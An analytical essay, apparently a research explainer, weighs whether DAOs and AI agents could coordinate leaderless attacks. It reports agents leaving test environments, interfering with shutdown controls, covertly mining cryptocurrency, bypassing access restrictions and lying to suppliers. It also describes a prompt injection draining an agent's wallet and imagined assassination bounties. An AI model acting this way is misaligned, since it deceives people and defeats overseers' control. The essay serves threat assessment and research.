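# Leaderless attackers coordinated by decentralised autonomous organisations: the threat model and whether it is realistic

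## The hypothetical and the terms needed to follow it

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group with a shared pool of money, which software pays out under rules that members accept when they join. Most DAOs have ordinary purposes, such as running a currency exchange, giving grants to programmers or buying art. A small body of writing in security studies and computer science considers a hypothetical hostile DAO that pays strangers to build, program and use attack systems. The workers need not meet one another or know who provided the money, and there is no commander for the police to arrest.

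Security specialists would call this a threat model, a description of who might attack, by what steps, with what resources, and against what defences. A cyclist who buys a heavier lock because local thieves carry bolt cutters has a threat model. A threat model can fail by leaving out a real attacker or by crediting an attacker with abilities that nobody has. People who take the hostile DAO seriously worry about leaving out a real attacker, while sceptics think the scenario assumes too much.

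### Blockchains, contracts and DAOs

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) defines it as a "replicated state machine" that maintains a "hash-linked log". "Replicated" means that every participating computer holds its own copy and uses the same procedure to agree on additions, so the record survives even if some of the computers fail or are run dishonestly. "Hash-linked" means that each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later tampering easy to detect. Anyone may contribute a computer to the public blockchains that matter for DAOs, of which Ethereum is the best known, and users appear on them under strings of characters instead of names.

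A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when coded conditions are met. Garfinkel compares it to a vending machine, which completes a sale without a shopkeeper. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014), gives a fuller example. A customer wants a website and locks $500 in a contract. If the builder finishes and the customer agrees, the contract releases the money to the builder. The builder can also quit and give up the fee. If the two disagree about whether the site is finished, a judge decides after seven days who gets the $500. The code moves the money in every case, but it cannot determine whether the website is finished, so the example needs a customer and a judge. A *criminal* smart contract works the same way but offers payment for a crime.

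Once someone has put a smart contract on a blockchain, in most cases not even its author can alter it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, attribute both the appeal and the danger of smart contracts to this permanence, because a worker can rely on a promised payment without trusting the person who promised it, but a harmful promise is just as hard to withdraw.

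Contracts can act only on information that is on the blockchain, so they need an oracle, a service that reports facts about the outside world. Garfinkel's example is a bet on tomorrow's temperature. The two bettors could name a friend whose signed report settles the bet, or ask several people who do not know each other and pay only those whose figure falls within a degree of the median. Either way, the contract guarantees only that money will move if a certain report arrives, not that the report is true. Temperature is an easy case because anyone with a thermometer can check it.

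Garfinkel defines a DAO as an organisation with its own pool of assets, in which smart contracts among the members determine how it uses those assets. The members are usually token holders, people who own digital units that carry a vote or a share. Holders of the UNI token, for instance, vote on the fees of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Most DAOs give one vote per token rather than per person, and the tokens are for sale. The first famous DAO, a 2016 venture fund called The DAO, raised about $150 million before a hacker drained much of it. Another, ConstitutionDAO, collected over $40 million within days from thousands of people who wanted to buy a rare copy of the US Constitution. It lost the auction, and its smart contract refunded the contributors.

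*Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and the Anti-Money Laundering Challenge* (Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon, 2026) puts the number of DAOs at about fifty thousand in January 2025, with over $30 billion in their treasuries. By the end of that year, more than eleven million participants held governance tokens. The treasuries average about $600,000 per DAO, but the typical DAO outside financial services must be far poorer, because DAOs behind lending, trading and other financial services held about $25 billion between them by mid-2025. These totals are good evidence that software can gather and hold large sums for people who have never met, but they are not evidence that it can run a workshop.

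Some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) have an office and a named person in charge. Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon distinguish "pure" DAOs, which consist only of smart contracts, from hybrids that keep a company or foundation for administrative and regulatory work, and from DAOs that register under special laws such as Wyoming's. The hypothetical organisation would have to be a pure DAO, because a registered office would give the police an address.

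### Where the idea came from

Leaderless resistance is violence or protest by individuals and small cells that share a cause but take no orders. Ulius Amoss, a former US intelligence officer, developed the concept in the early 1950s to protect anti-Soviet cells in Eastern Europe from infiltration. Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan member, popularised it on the American far right in 1983 and again in 1992. Because the cells have no contact, an informer in one cannot betray the others. The lack of contact also leaves them without shared funds or a way to divide a large task among themselves, both of which a DAO would, in theory, provide.

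The technological half of the idea developed separately. In 1994 Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist, argued in *The Cyphernomicon* that encryption and digital cash would create anonymous markets beyond the reach of states, including markets for killing. Jim Bell's essay *Assassination Politics* (1995) proposed that an organisation collect anonymous donations and pay whoever correctly "predicted" the date of an official's death. In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), a game designer's program starts up at the news of his death and recruits people to carry out his plans. Krishnan (2020), in *Blockchain Empowers Social Resistance and Terrorism*, brought DAOs into security studies by arguing that they would let resistance and terrorist groups operate in a "truly leaderless, coordinated, and highly decentralized fashion". A year later Garfinkel observed that terror groups at risk of losing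 their leaders would have reason to become DAOs if they could, but added that the usefulness of DAOs for almost any purpose was still unproven.

### Six jobs

Any organisation that pays people to attack something has to do six jobs, whether it has a leader or not.

1. **Raise money.** Backers need a way to contribute, and the organisation needs somewhere to keep the funds.
2. **Decide.** Something has to settle what the money is for, how much each task is worth, and what to do when a plan goes wrong.
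3. **Hire.** The organisation must find people with the right skills, agree terms with them and rely on their silence.
4. **Build and program.** Separate workers have to produce parts and software that function together.
5. **Confirm the work.** Before paying, the organisation has to establish that the task is complete and that the person claiming the fee is the one who did it.
6. **Survive arrests and seizures.** Governments weaken groups by killing or arresting their leaders, a tactic known as decapitation, and they also confiscate money and equipment. The organisation has to carry on afterwards.

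The dispute over the threat model is about how many of these jobs software can do. Lawful DAOs show that it can do some of them. ConstitutionDAO raised money through a smart contract, and thousands of DAOs use smart contracts to count votes and pay out funds. There is much less evidence that software can do the other jobs. Moloch DAO, which makes grants to blockchain projects, automatically admits members and releases money after a vote, but Garfinkel notes that its members manage everything else without smart contracts, largely through unwritten norms. Someone still has to read the applications and judge whether a project deserves support.

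Buterin described a DAO as an entity that lives on the internet but "heavily relies on hiring individuals" for whatever the program cannot do, a design he summed up as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". The work left to people is manageable for a grant-making body, but in the hypothetical organisation it includes the building, the programming and the attack itself. Hiring also depends on verification, because a contract that cannot confirm the work will either pay frauds or refuse honest claims, and both make hiring harder.

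### Three versions of the organisation

Discussions of the hypothetical are often confused because "autonomous" has no settled meaning. Hassan and De Filippi (2021), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, trace the term to enthusiasts who in 2013 described companies that would run "without any human involvement". They report that it remains unclear whether a DAO must work without human intervention, or whether it is enough that no small group can control it. The difference matters greatly for a threat model because it determines whom the police could look for. It helps to distinguish three versions of the hypothetical organisation.

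Someone proposes a task and a fee, token holders vote, and a smart contract releases the money if the proposal passes. The human participants are the voters, the people who write proposals, the programmers who wrote the contracts, and the hired workers. "Leaderless" here means that nobody holds a permanent office with the power to command, though power may still be unevenly spread. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on lawful DAOs and cites an analysis of 342 of them in which voters with more than 5% of the vote on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Average turnout was about 6.3%, against 70–80% in ordinary corporations. In a separate study of 872 DAOs, developers, administrators and other insiders had enough votes, on average, to steer the organisation alone in about one case in thirteen. A hostile DAO with similar voting patterns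 would have something close to a leadership, though a pseudonymous one.

**Fixed code pays and nobody votes.** The contract's author sets the terms once, and anyone who meets them collects. Bitcoin, a harmless example, uses a formula to pay the owners of the computers that maintain its record, and no manager decides to take them on. After launch, this version is close to literally leaderless because nobody's orders count, but nobody is responsible for correcting mistakes either. In 2013 two releases of Bitcoin's software disagreed about whether a block of transactions was valid, and the record split in two. The operators of the large mining pools, which combine many users' computing power, agreed in an online chat room which branch to abandon. After six hours the branch they kept overtook the other. Buterin, who otherwise counts Bitcoin as a DAO, called this an imperfection in its autonomy.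 In the hostile case, the remaining humans are the donors, the workers, whoever feeds reports to the contract, and the author, who may have walked away or died.

**An AI agent manages.** An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an account or a wallet. Here the agent would break the plan into tasks, correspond with applicants, assess their work and pay them. Unlike fixed code, it could change the plan, and it would not have to wait for a vote. Marino and Juels point out that cryptocurrency lets an agent raise capital, buy goods and services, and hire people to act in the physical world. Balietti and colleagues describe a lawful forerunner, Ailve DAO, in which an agent analyses proposals, votes on them and pays out funds. Under Buterin's classification, an agent that needed no people at all would not be a DAO, but the hypothetical includes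 an agent that depends on a treasury and hired workers.

The third organisation is leaderless only if nobody can stop its agent or rewrite its instructions. Anyone who could do so would effectively be its leader, and arresting that person could end the operation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, calls an agent that cannot be shut down an "unstoppable autonomous agent". Someone might release such an agent deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary services might escape its operator's control and copy itself elsewhere. The organisation would then have a manager that police could not arrest. They could still pursue whoever launched the agent, the backers, the owners of the computers it runs on, and the workers who build and use the attack systems.

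## The case that software can take the place of a leader

The commander of a violent group chooses its targets, holds its money, decides what each member will do and receive, and punishes anyone who cheats. Members who would not trust one another can work together because they all answer to the same person, which is also why the police can cripple a group by arresting that person. People who take the threat of hostile DAOs seriously argue that a smart contract could do much of this work. It can hold money and make promised payments, and nobody can arrest or bribe it.

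### Cooperation between strangers

Krishnan, who teaches security studies at East Carolina University, makes the broadest claim. The internet had already brought resistance movements and terrorists looser networks, social media campaigns and attackers who act alone. He expects blockchains to change these groups further, because on a blockchain "strangers can cooperate without the need for having to trust each other", since code fixes the terms of their dealings. He predicts that groups will collect donations worldwide, publish propaganda that censors cannot remove, and hold assets that governments cannot easily confiscate. (His abstract reads "can easily confiscate", evidently a slip.) He considers leaderless coordination more important than any of these gains.

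His list of groups includes transparency campaigners, pro-democracy movements, hacktivists (who use hacking as a form of protest), revolutionaries, terrorist organisations and criminal syndicates. His argument covers all of them because a contract runs the same code whoever uses it. According to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, one use of the term "decentralised autonomous organisation" in the 1990s was for nonviolent action in the counter-globalisation movement.

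The breadth of Krishnan's account has drawn criticism. CorujaTejedora, who shared the article on a forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, praised its detail but objected that Krishnan does not examine the stigma of activists as terrorists, and warned that governments facing protest could easily abuse the account. The breadth also weakens the account as a threat assessment. A protest movement can recruit and discuss its plans openly, so its success with a DAO would be weak evidence that people who must hide what they are doing could succeed with one.

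Krishnan asks governments to be "more proactive" about blockchain technology, so as to mitigate some of the dangers to political stability that he foresees.

### Why criminals stay disorganised

Garfinkel proposes a mechanism from the economics of institutions. People often fail to make agreements that would benefit all of them. Economists call this a collective action problem and attribute it to transaction costs, which Garfinkel divides into three kinds. Search costs come from finding partners and learning enough to know that a deal is worth making. Bargaining costs come from settling the terms. Commitment costs include what people spend on making sure that the others comply and the losses they risk if the others do not.

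He gives the example of a village with a shared grazing field. If every family limits its herd, the grass survives, but each family gains by cheating. Gathering the villagers and agreeing on a limit involves search and bargaining costs. Commitment costs include watching the field, punishing cheats, and the grass lost to undetected cheating. A rational family will refuse the agreement if its share of these costs exceeds its share of the benefit. Cutting one kind of cost therefore produces new agreements only where that cost was large enough to prevent them.

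Law-abiding people keep transaction costs down with courts, banks and public reputations, which criminals mostly have to do without. A drug dealer cannot sue someone who steals the product, and someone hiring a hitman cannot check online reviews. As a result, Garfinkel argues, groups with an interest in crime are much less organised and effective than they could be. Some use private enforcement, such as the Mafia enforcer he gives as an example. But an enforcer usually answers to a boss, so this tends to bring back the hierarchy that makes a group vulnerable to arrests.

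A smart contract lowers the commitment cost because a worker can see that the money is in place before starting, and the payer cannot back out afterwards. Garfinkel draws on a paper by the computer scientists Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, who describe contracts that would commit a payer to reward various crimes. He judged some of their schemes impractical with existing technology and others already fairly practical, and saw no fundamental barrier to any of them. Smart contracts may also reduce bargaining costs, because programmers can reuse old code and any number of people can join an open-ended contract on the same terms. Neither saving helps an organisation find capable people.

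Garfinkel is much more doubtful about lawful uses, and the contrast helps the case for the hostile DAO. He imagines a lobbying fund that takes each supporter's donation only if enough others give too. A smart contract could run it, but so could an ordinary crowdfunding company like Kickstarter. If few such companies exist, the lack of a trustworthy intermediary may not be what holds these groups back. Terrorists, however, could not use such a company, so a DAO may be worth using for them even if it is clumsy. Garfinkel makes a similar point about countries with corrupt or incompetent institutions. Cryptocurrency need not be better than a well-run currency to appeal to Venezuelans, because they do not have one.

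### What a DAO adds to a contract

A contract covers one bargain. A DAO adds a lasting pool of money and rules for spending it. Garfinkel identifies several features of DAOs that would matter to a group in hiding.

- **An immutable core.** No member, however influential, can stop the basic contracts from running as written. They would survive a complete turnover of members, and even a unanimous wish to change them. Arresting the founder, or persuading the founder to cooperate, would leave the code as it was. The drawback is that mistakes are equally durable, as investors in The DAO discovered.
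- **No home country.** The computers that maintain a public blockchain probably sit in dozens of countries. A state that wanted to disrupt a DAO's basic features would have to disrupt the whole blockchain, which would be costly and possibly unpopular with its lawful users.
- **Pseudonymous members.** Depending on the design, people can take part without giving their names. A member who falls into police hands may have no names to give up.

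He also lists a heavy reliance on contracts that spell out every case in advance, which he regards mainly as a reason for doubt.

Legal scholarship gives some support to the points about location and names. Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon argue that anti-money-laundering rules assume a central intermediary, such as a bank, that can check its customers and answer to a regulator. A DAO may have no such intermediary, and they worry that terrorists and sanctioned governments will exploit this gap to move money. Their analysis is therefore relevant to the hypothetical organisation's treasury, but much less to whether it could recruit workers.

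Because of these features, Garfinkel infers that criminal and terrorist groups at risk of being "beheaded" would want to become DAOs. He imagines a DAO that offers criminal smart contracts for politically motivated sabotage or terrorism and pays for them from a pool of anonymous donations. The donors would not need to know the attackers, and neither group would need a commander.

Garfinkel, who wrote most of his text in 2017, calls this discussion "especially speculative". The inference also has a gap, because even if a group might be safer without leaders, its leaders would have to approve the change and would lose their power. The incentive is clearer for a new group that has no leaders yet, or for donors who would rather pay for attacks than join a group.

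### A network with no administrator

A group's opponents can also attack its publicity and communication, because a company can close an extremist's account. Mott (2019), in *A Storm on the Horizon?*, examined Twister, a social network resembling Twitter that was built to prevent this. The programmer Miguel Freitas released it in 2014. He feared that the Brazilian state, or Twitter itself, might cut off information during a riot. Twister registers usernames on a blockchain and passes posts directly between users' computers. No administrator can delete a post or suspend an account, so the authorities have nobody to pressure into doing so.

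Mott explains the attraction with the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's idea of "trustless trust". Before blockchains, Werbach argued, people relied either on a central authority that enforced the rules or on the norms of a close-knit community. A blockchain lets them rely on a system's results without trusting anyone in it. The idea suits the hostile DAO well, since a scattered group of anonymous criminals has neither a central authority nor a close-knit community to rely on.

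Mott's evidence that extremists have reason to move is fairly good. In one study he cites, Twitter suspended only 3.4% of 20,000 pro-Islamic State accounts in the five months to January 2015. In another, it suspended at least 65% of such accounts in about two months of 2017. The samples differ, but that can't explain so large a change. Britain's Home Office counted more than 400 platforms that Islamic State supporters used in 2017. Samata Ullah, whom a British court jailed that year for terrorism offences, had written a blog on ZeroNet, another peer-to-peer network.

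However, Mott had no concrete evidence of extremist communities on Twister itself, and the network was tiny. In December 2017 he twice used an ordinary desktop computer to help maintain Twister's blockchain for four hours, and each time it produced about a third of all new blocks. On Bitcoin's blockchain, where industrial machines compete to produce blocks, it would have produced none. A network that small reaches few readers, and a determined opponent could disrupt it, although Mott thought that blocking new accounts would mostly harm innocent users.

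He predicts that the authorities may one day have to argue against extremist material because they can no longer have it removed. He adds that such material may be technically resilient without being socially resilient, since a post may fail to persuade anyone even if it can't be deleted. Similarly, a contract that nobody can cancel is worth little to its backers if no competent person takes up the offer.

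### What armed groups do already

Wang and Qiu (2025), in *The Social Movement Evolution of Non-State Armed Groups*, examine the tools that armed groups have used. They begin with how fragile these groups are. An early estimate by the terrorism scholar David Rapoport was that about 90% of groups of certain types fail within a year, and that half of the survivors do not last more than a decade. Later studies are less bleak but still find that most groups are short-lived. Wang and Qiu treat an armed group as an organisation like any other, which needs recruits, training, money, supplies and communication. They predict that blockchains and related tools will make all of these easier to obtain, and so make groups more decentralised and harder to destroy.

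Wang and Qiu draw their evidence from two cases. One is AlphaBay, a market on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. It opened in 2014 and handled nearly $1 billion in illegal trade, mostly unrelated to political violence. Wang and Qiu cite reports that Islamic State and its sympathisers used it to distribute manuals and obtain false papers. They describe AlphaBay as decentralised, but an international police investigation closed it in July 2017. A market that police can close in one operation is not decentralised in the way the hostile DAO would need to be.

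The other case is Islamic State's use of cryptocurrency. In January 2015 a supporter raised five bitcoins, then worth about $1,000, before the FBI shut down his account. That August a hacker tried to extort two bitcoins from an American company. Wang and Qiu call the incidents of that year "largely episodic", but the sums have grown since. Citing the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, they report that groups supporting Islamic State in Tajikistan raised about $2 million in 2022 and that cryptocurrency paid for part of the March 2024 attack in Moscow.

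It is therefore well established that armed groups can raise and move money this way. Wang and Qiu's two cases do not show that the money makes these groups leaderless or helps them last longer. Islamic State and the Somali armed group al-Shabaab both have leaders, and Wang and Qiu report that a member of al-Shabaab's leadership oversees its cryptocurrency network. The article also does not compare groups that use these tools with similar groups that do not, and it mentions DAOs only as a label in a diagram.

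### The argument in eight premises

Stated in full, the case needs more than Krishnan's claim about trust or Garfinkel's about incentives.

1. A government can cripple a violent group by removing its leaders. This needs evidence from the history of such groups.
2. Leaders matter mainly because they make promises credible. What counts as leading is a conceptual question, but why members follow a commander is an empirical one.
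3. A smart contract can keep a promise to pay with nobody in charge. This is conceptual, since it follows from how smart contracts work, and lawful DAOs bear it out.
4. A DAO can decide what to pay for without acquiring a leader in practice. A definition can settle who is a leader, but only evidence can show how power is spread.
5. The contract can learn whether someone has done the work. It is a conceptual point that the contract needs a report from outside. How reliable reports of a crime would be needs evidence.
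6. Capable people will accept the work. This needs evidence.
7. The work of people who never meet will fit together. This needs evidence too.
8. Governments have no other way to stop the organisation. An unalterable contract has no off switch, which is conceptual, but evidence must show whether pressure on donors, workers and exchanges would be enough.

If all eight hold, a DAO could organise violence and no arrest would end it.

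Believers and sceptics disagree most over whether leaders mainly serve to make promises credible, and the evidence is mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites the terrorism scholar Assaf Moghadam, who argues that armed groups can cooperate without a shared ideology when a particular exchange benefits both sides. That favours the believers, because a contract suits a one-off exchange. The same work cites a 2020 study of Indonesian terrorist networks, based on documents and interviews with detainees, which found that personal trust in operational leaders mattered more than ideology. If people take part in violence because they know and trust the person asking, a guarantee of payment does not replace what the leader provides. A believer could answer that the Indonesian groups had no alternative to personal trust, so their behaviour cannot show what people would do if they had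 one. That reply is fair, but it leaves the believers' claim about leaders without positive support.

*The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) also notes that lawful DAOs have concentrated voting power and low turnout, which casts doubt on whether a DAO stays leaderless. Buterin also warned in 2014 that there is little difference between making decisions and controlling all the information behind them, so the people who feed data to a DAO could collude to empty its treasury. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), he now considers the usual design, in which token holders vote, inefficient and open to capture, and he wants better oracles, ways to settle disputes on the blockchain, and stronger privacy. Someone who believes software can replace a leader can read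 this as a list of repairs under way. Fixed code that pays without any vote would avoid captured votes but could not change its plans.

Lesser threats require fewer assumptions. A group that keeps its commander and uses a DAO only as a treasury needs little more than a contract that pays as promised and funds that governments cannot easily seize. Garfinkel's sabotage fund also requires a way to find willing attackers and confirm what they did. But if one person can carry out the sabotage alone, the fund does not need separately hired workers to build anything together.

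## The case that AI agents supply the missing manager

A smart contract can pay for a task only if someone has described the task in advance. If one hired worker delivers software that does not run on the machine another has built, the contract can pay or withhold the fee, but it cannot find out what went wrong, order a correction or look for a replacement. Token holders could vote on what to do, but voting takes time and reveals the organisation's plans to every member, including any informer.

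Economists call an agreement that leaves some cases open an incomplete contract. Companies handle the gaps by giving a manager authority to decide as problems come up. The newer view is that an AI agent could manage the hired workers, while the DAO did little more than hold the money. The scenario would then need a competent agent that goes along with the plan and that nobody can switch off, rather than voters who agree or a programmer who foresaw everything.

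### Money that no bank controls

AI agents can already spend ordinary money through products from several payment companies. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency and smart contracts bring kinds of harm that ordinary money does not, and they trace these harms to four properties of blockchains.

They use "sovereignty" to mean that no bank or other intermediary can block a payment. An agent with its own wallet could keep renting computers and paying workers even if its owner or a court wanted it to stop.

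Payments are immutable, as contracts are, so an agent could do lasting damage by mistake. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Marino and Juels also expect a "long tail" of harm, because a fraudulent contract can keep attracting victims after the agent that published it is gone.

Pseudonymity makes an agent's payments hard to trace and hard to distinguish from a person's. Workers it hires and companies that rent it computing power might not know they are dealing with software. Researchers would also struggle to estimate how much harm agents were doing, because they could not reliably identify the agents' transactions.

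The last property is "trustless" payment through a smart contract. Marino and Juels apply the older argument about criminal smart contracts, which Juels helped develop, to an AI employer. Guaranteed payment would help an agent attract accomplices who would otherwise distrust it, as well as honest suppliers who don't know whom they are serving.

They illustrate this with an imaginary agent whose owner tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which is hard to remove or trace to the agent. It bets some of the proceeds on the deaths of politicians, then publishes a contract offering a bounty for killing them, which could remain in place after the agent is gone. This is close to Jim Bell's *Assassination Politics*, with software in place of the anonymous donors.

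The example makes a stronger case that an agent could handle the money than that it could manage the attackers. The agent does nothing after publishing the bounty, so it never briefs or corrects anyone. As with any other fixed contract, it is also hard to establish who did what. An agent that stayed involved would be more worrying, but the example does not show that one could do so successfully.

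Marino and Juels acknowledge several gaps in their case. People may reveal who they are when they exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The issuers of some stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them. Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once. Marino and Juels also answer a possible objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes committed by agents instead of people. They reply that agents operate at a larger scale than people, make errors of their own, and may pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

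A flexible manager also weakens the guarantee that was supposed to attract strangers. A worker can inspect a fixed contract and see what will release the money. If an agent decides whether the work is good enough, the worker has to trust its judgement and honesty. The agent can also be tricked into giving its money away. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, a popular agent with its own funds, which sent $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency to an attacker who had slipped commands into its instructions. If an agent discussed paid crimes with strangers, many of them, including the police, would have a reason to try the same trick.

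### Agents that nobody can switch off

The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group spanning several universities, updated the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* in August 2026. The survey treats unstoppable autonomous agents as a separate threat. Such an agent cannot be shut down and may have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other outside tools.

To keep running, an agent needs a computer, access to an AI model, and enough income to pay for both. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which considers what happens to agents when their owners die, calls this balance of income and expenses a "digital metabolism". The agent must also control its own money. Some agents now run inside sealed sections of computer chips that hide their cryptographic keys even from the person who launched them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems able to acquire,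 manage and spend resources by themselves are a new kind of AI.

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs early versions of self-funding agents. They have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their costs, and create successors. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, some survived under real market pressure and others died out. This is decent evidence that an agent can cover its own costs for a time, but it also shows that an agent nobody can switch off may still run out of money.

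A trading agent that does its job well pays for its own computers. An attack costs money and usually earns none, so an agent that organises sabotage needs donors or a second business. Theft is one conceivable source of income. In a benchmark that the survey cites, agents designed exploits for flawed smart contracts that would have yielded more than $4.6 million. But theft gives victims and investigators a reason to look for the agent before it has carried out any sabotage.

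According to the survey, existing models have made live copies of themselves on the same machine, and Anthropic's Mythos model has found and exploited previously unknown software flaws without human help, but copying onto outside computers is still a future capability. The survey cites tests by Black and colleagues in which models managed many of the component steps, such as renting a machine from a cloud provider, but struggled particularly with identity checks and could not complete the whole sequence. Those tests date from 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about what the best ones can do now.

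"Unstoppable" also covers several degrees of independence. An agent may control its own keys but still depend on a model that runs on a company's servers, and that company can cut it off. If an agent runs a freely downloadable model on rented computers, no single company can cut off its access to the model, though it still has to keep paying for the machines. The survey leaves open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down such an agent when no single party has the authority to intervene.

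### What agents can manage at the end of 2026

The length of task that leading agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to figures in the survey from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A more direct measure is the Remote Labor Index, the share of real freelance projects that an agent completes at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026.

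Those projects test whether an agent can do the work itself. The hypothetical organisation's agent would also have to manage a budget and deal with suppliers for months, and early agents were poor at this. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine business. One wrongly concluded that the business had failed and declared it a matter for the FBI. Another believed it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius ran a real shop and did little better. It told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

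Agents have since become much better at running the simulated business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182 after a simulated year of competition. The breakdowns of 2025 are therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the agent-manager. However, a vending business is routine and legal, and its suppliers want to be found, whereas an agent hiring for a crime would have to deal with people who hide, lie about their skills or work for the police.

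The record also involved dishonesty, since Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids. In its conference talk *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026* (2026), Andon Labs, which runs the test, listed price-fixing and lying to suppliers and about refunds among the behaviour it had seen from agents. People who fear criminal agents may take this as a sign that an agent would be willing to break the law. Dishonesty is also a handicap for a criminal employer, because its workers could not sue and would have to decide whether to believe its promises.

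### Workers who each know a little

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the fullest account of what such a manager might do with people. Krook compares the manager to the planner in a heist film, who assembles a team of specialists and may be the only one who knows the whole plan. He argues that AI agents will soon be able to play this part by hiring people online. Marketplaces where agents hire humans already exist. One person might rent a van and another deliver a parcel, neither knowing the other exists.

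Much earlier research assumed that AI would need advanced robots before it could commit physical crimes. Krook replies that a hired person can already do everything the robot would be needed for, such as driving, lifting things and telling whether food smells bad. The agent needs only a way to pay and an account on a hiring platform.

People have long divided crimes among unwitting helpers. An AI agent could do this without a human planner, who in an ordinary conspiracy can be arrested and persuaded to testify. It could also correspond with many workers at once without tiring, and fit their work together. A fixed contract can offer the same job to any number of people but cannot coordinate what they do.

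Leaders also encourage people, and Krook describes a case in which a chatbot did so. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police later arrested him on royal grounds, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. The case suggests that software can win some of the personal trust that mattered so much in the Indonesian networks. But Chail brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so his conviction is not evidence that an agent could talk a stranger into violence.

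The most serious problem with Krook's argument is that secrecy and coordination conflict. A task innocent enough to give an unsuspecting stranger usually contributes little to an attack. At some point a worker has to build or do something visibly dangerous, and that worker will understand at least part of the plan. Workers who do not know what their task is for are also less able to notice mistakes. Krook observes that the original plan in a heist film almost always fails and the mastermind has to improvise. An agent improvising with workers who do not know the plan would quickly have to explain more to them.

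A group whose agent plans everything is also less leaderless than it appears. The agent keeps the whole plan, its messages to every worker and its payment records in one place. Investigators who obtained those records would learn more than they could from any member of a leaderless cell. Even if they could not imprison the agent, they could identify the people it had hired.

Krook also considers a more ordinary scenario, in which a user wants something legal but the agent goes beyond its instructions. For example, the user asks it to make money, and it does so through fraud. Some users might keep such a request vague so that they could deny responsibility later. There would still be a person behind the agent for the police to find, although it might be hard to prove that person's intent.

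### Attacks that people order and attacks that agents choose

The evidence is much stronger for agents that people direct at a target than for agents that choose one themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. Agents carried out some 80–90% of the operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and conventional weapons development. Only one case, which involved illicit copying of a model's abilities, featured the company's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show how common such misuse is.

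Most of this evidence concerns crimes that people can commit through a computer. TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, rates how far criminals have adopted AI across the main kinds of cryptocurrency crime. Its overall score rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams are furthest ahead, followed by hacking and ransomware, while narcotics and darknet markets are still at the earliest stage. The company has a commercial interest in the threat and designed the composite index itself, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores. AI has so far made the least difference in the drug trade, which needs people to handle and deliver goods, as the hypothetical organisation would.

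Agents also do harmful things that nobody asked for. Marino and Juels recount that researchers at Alibaba found an agent they were developing had opened covert network connections to mine cryptocurrency. During 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and took unauthorised actions, according to Defense One's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026). Mawson's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls.

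Many unrequested actions are minor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token. The company found minimal real-world impact in these cases. The actions resemble those of an employee who cuts corners to finish a job. None of the incidents described here comes close to an agent deciding to attack somebody and hiring people to do it.

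### When an agent's business loses money

The best experimental evidence on how an agent might turn to crime by itself comes from *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers studied what an agent does when its owner has told it to make money and it starts losing money instead. They report 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. They first tested the models available when they submitted the paper, then repeated the work in December 2026 with 16 newer ones. Two of these were "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

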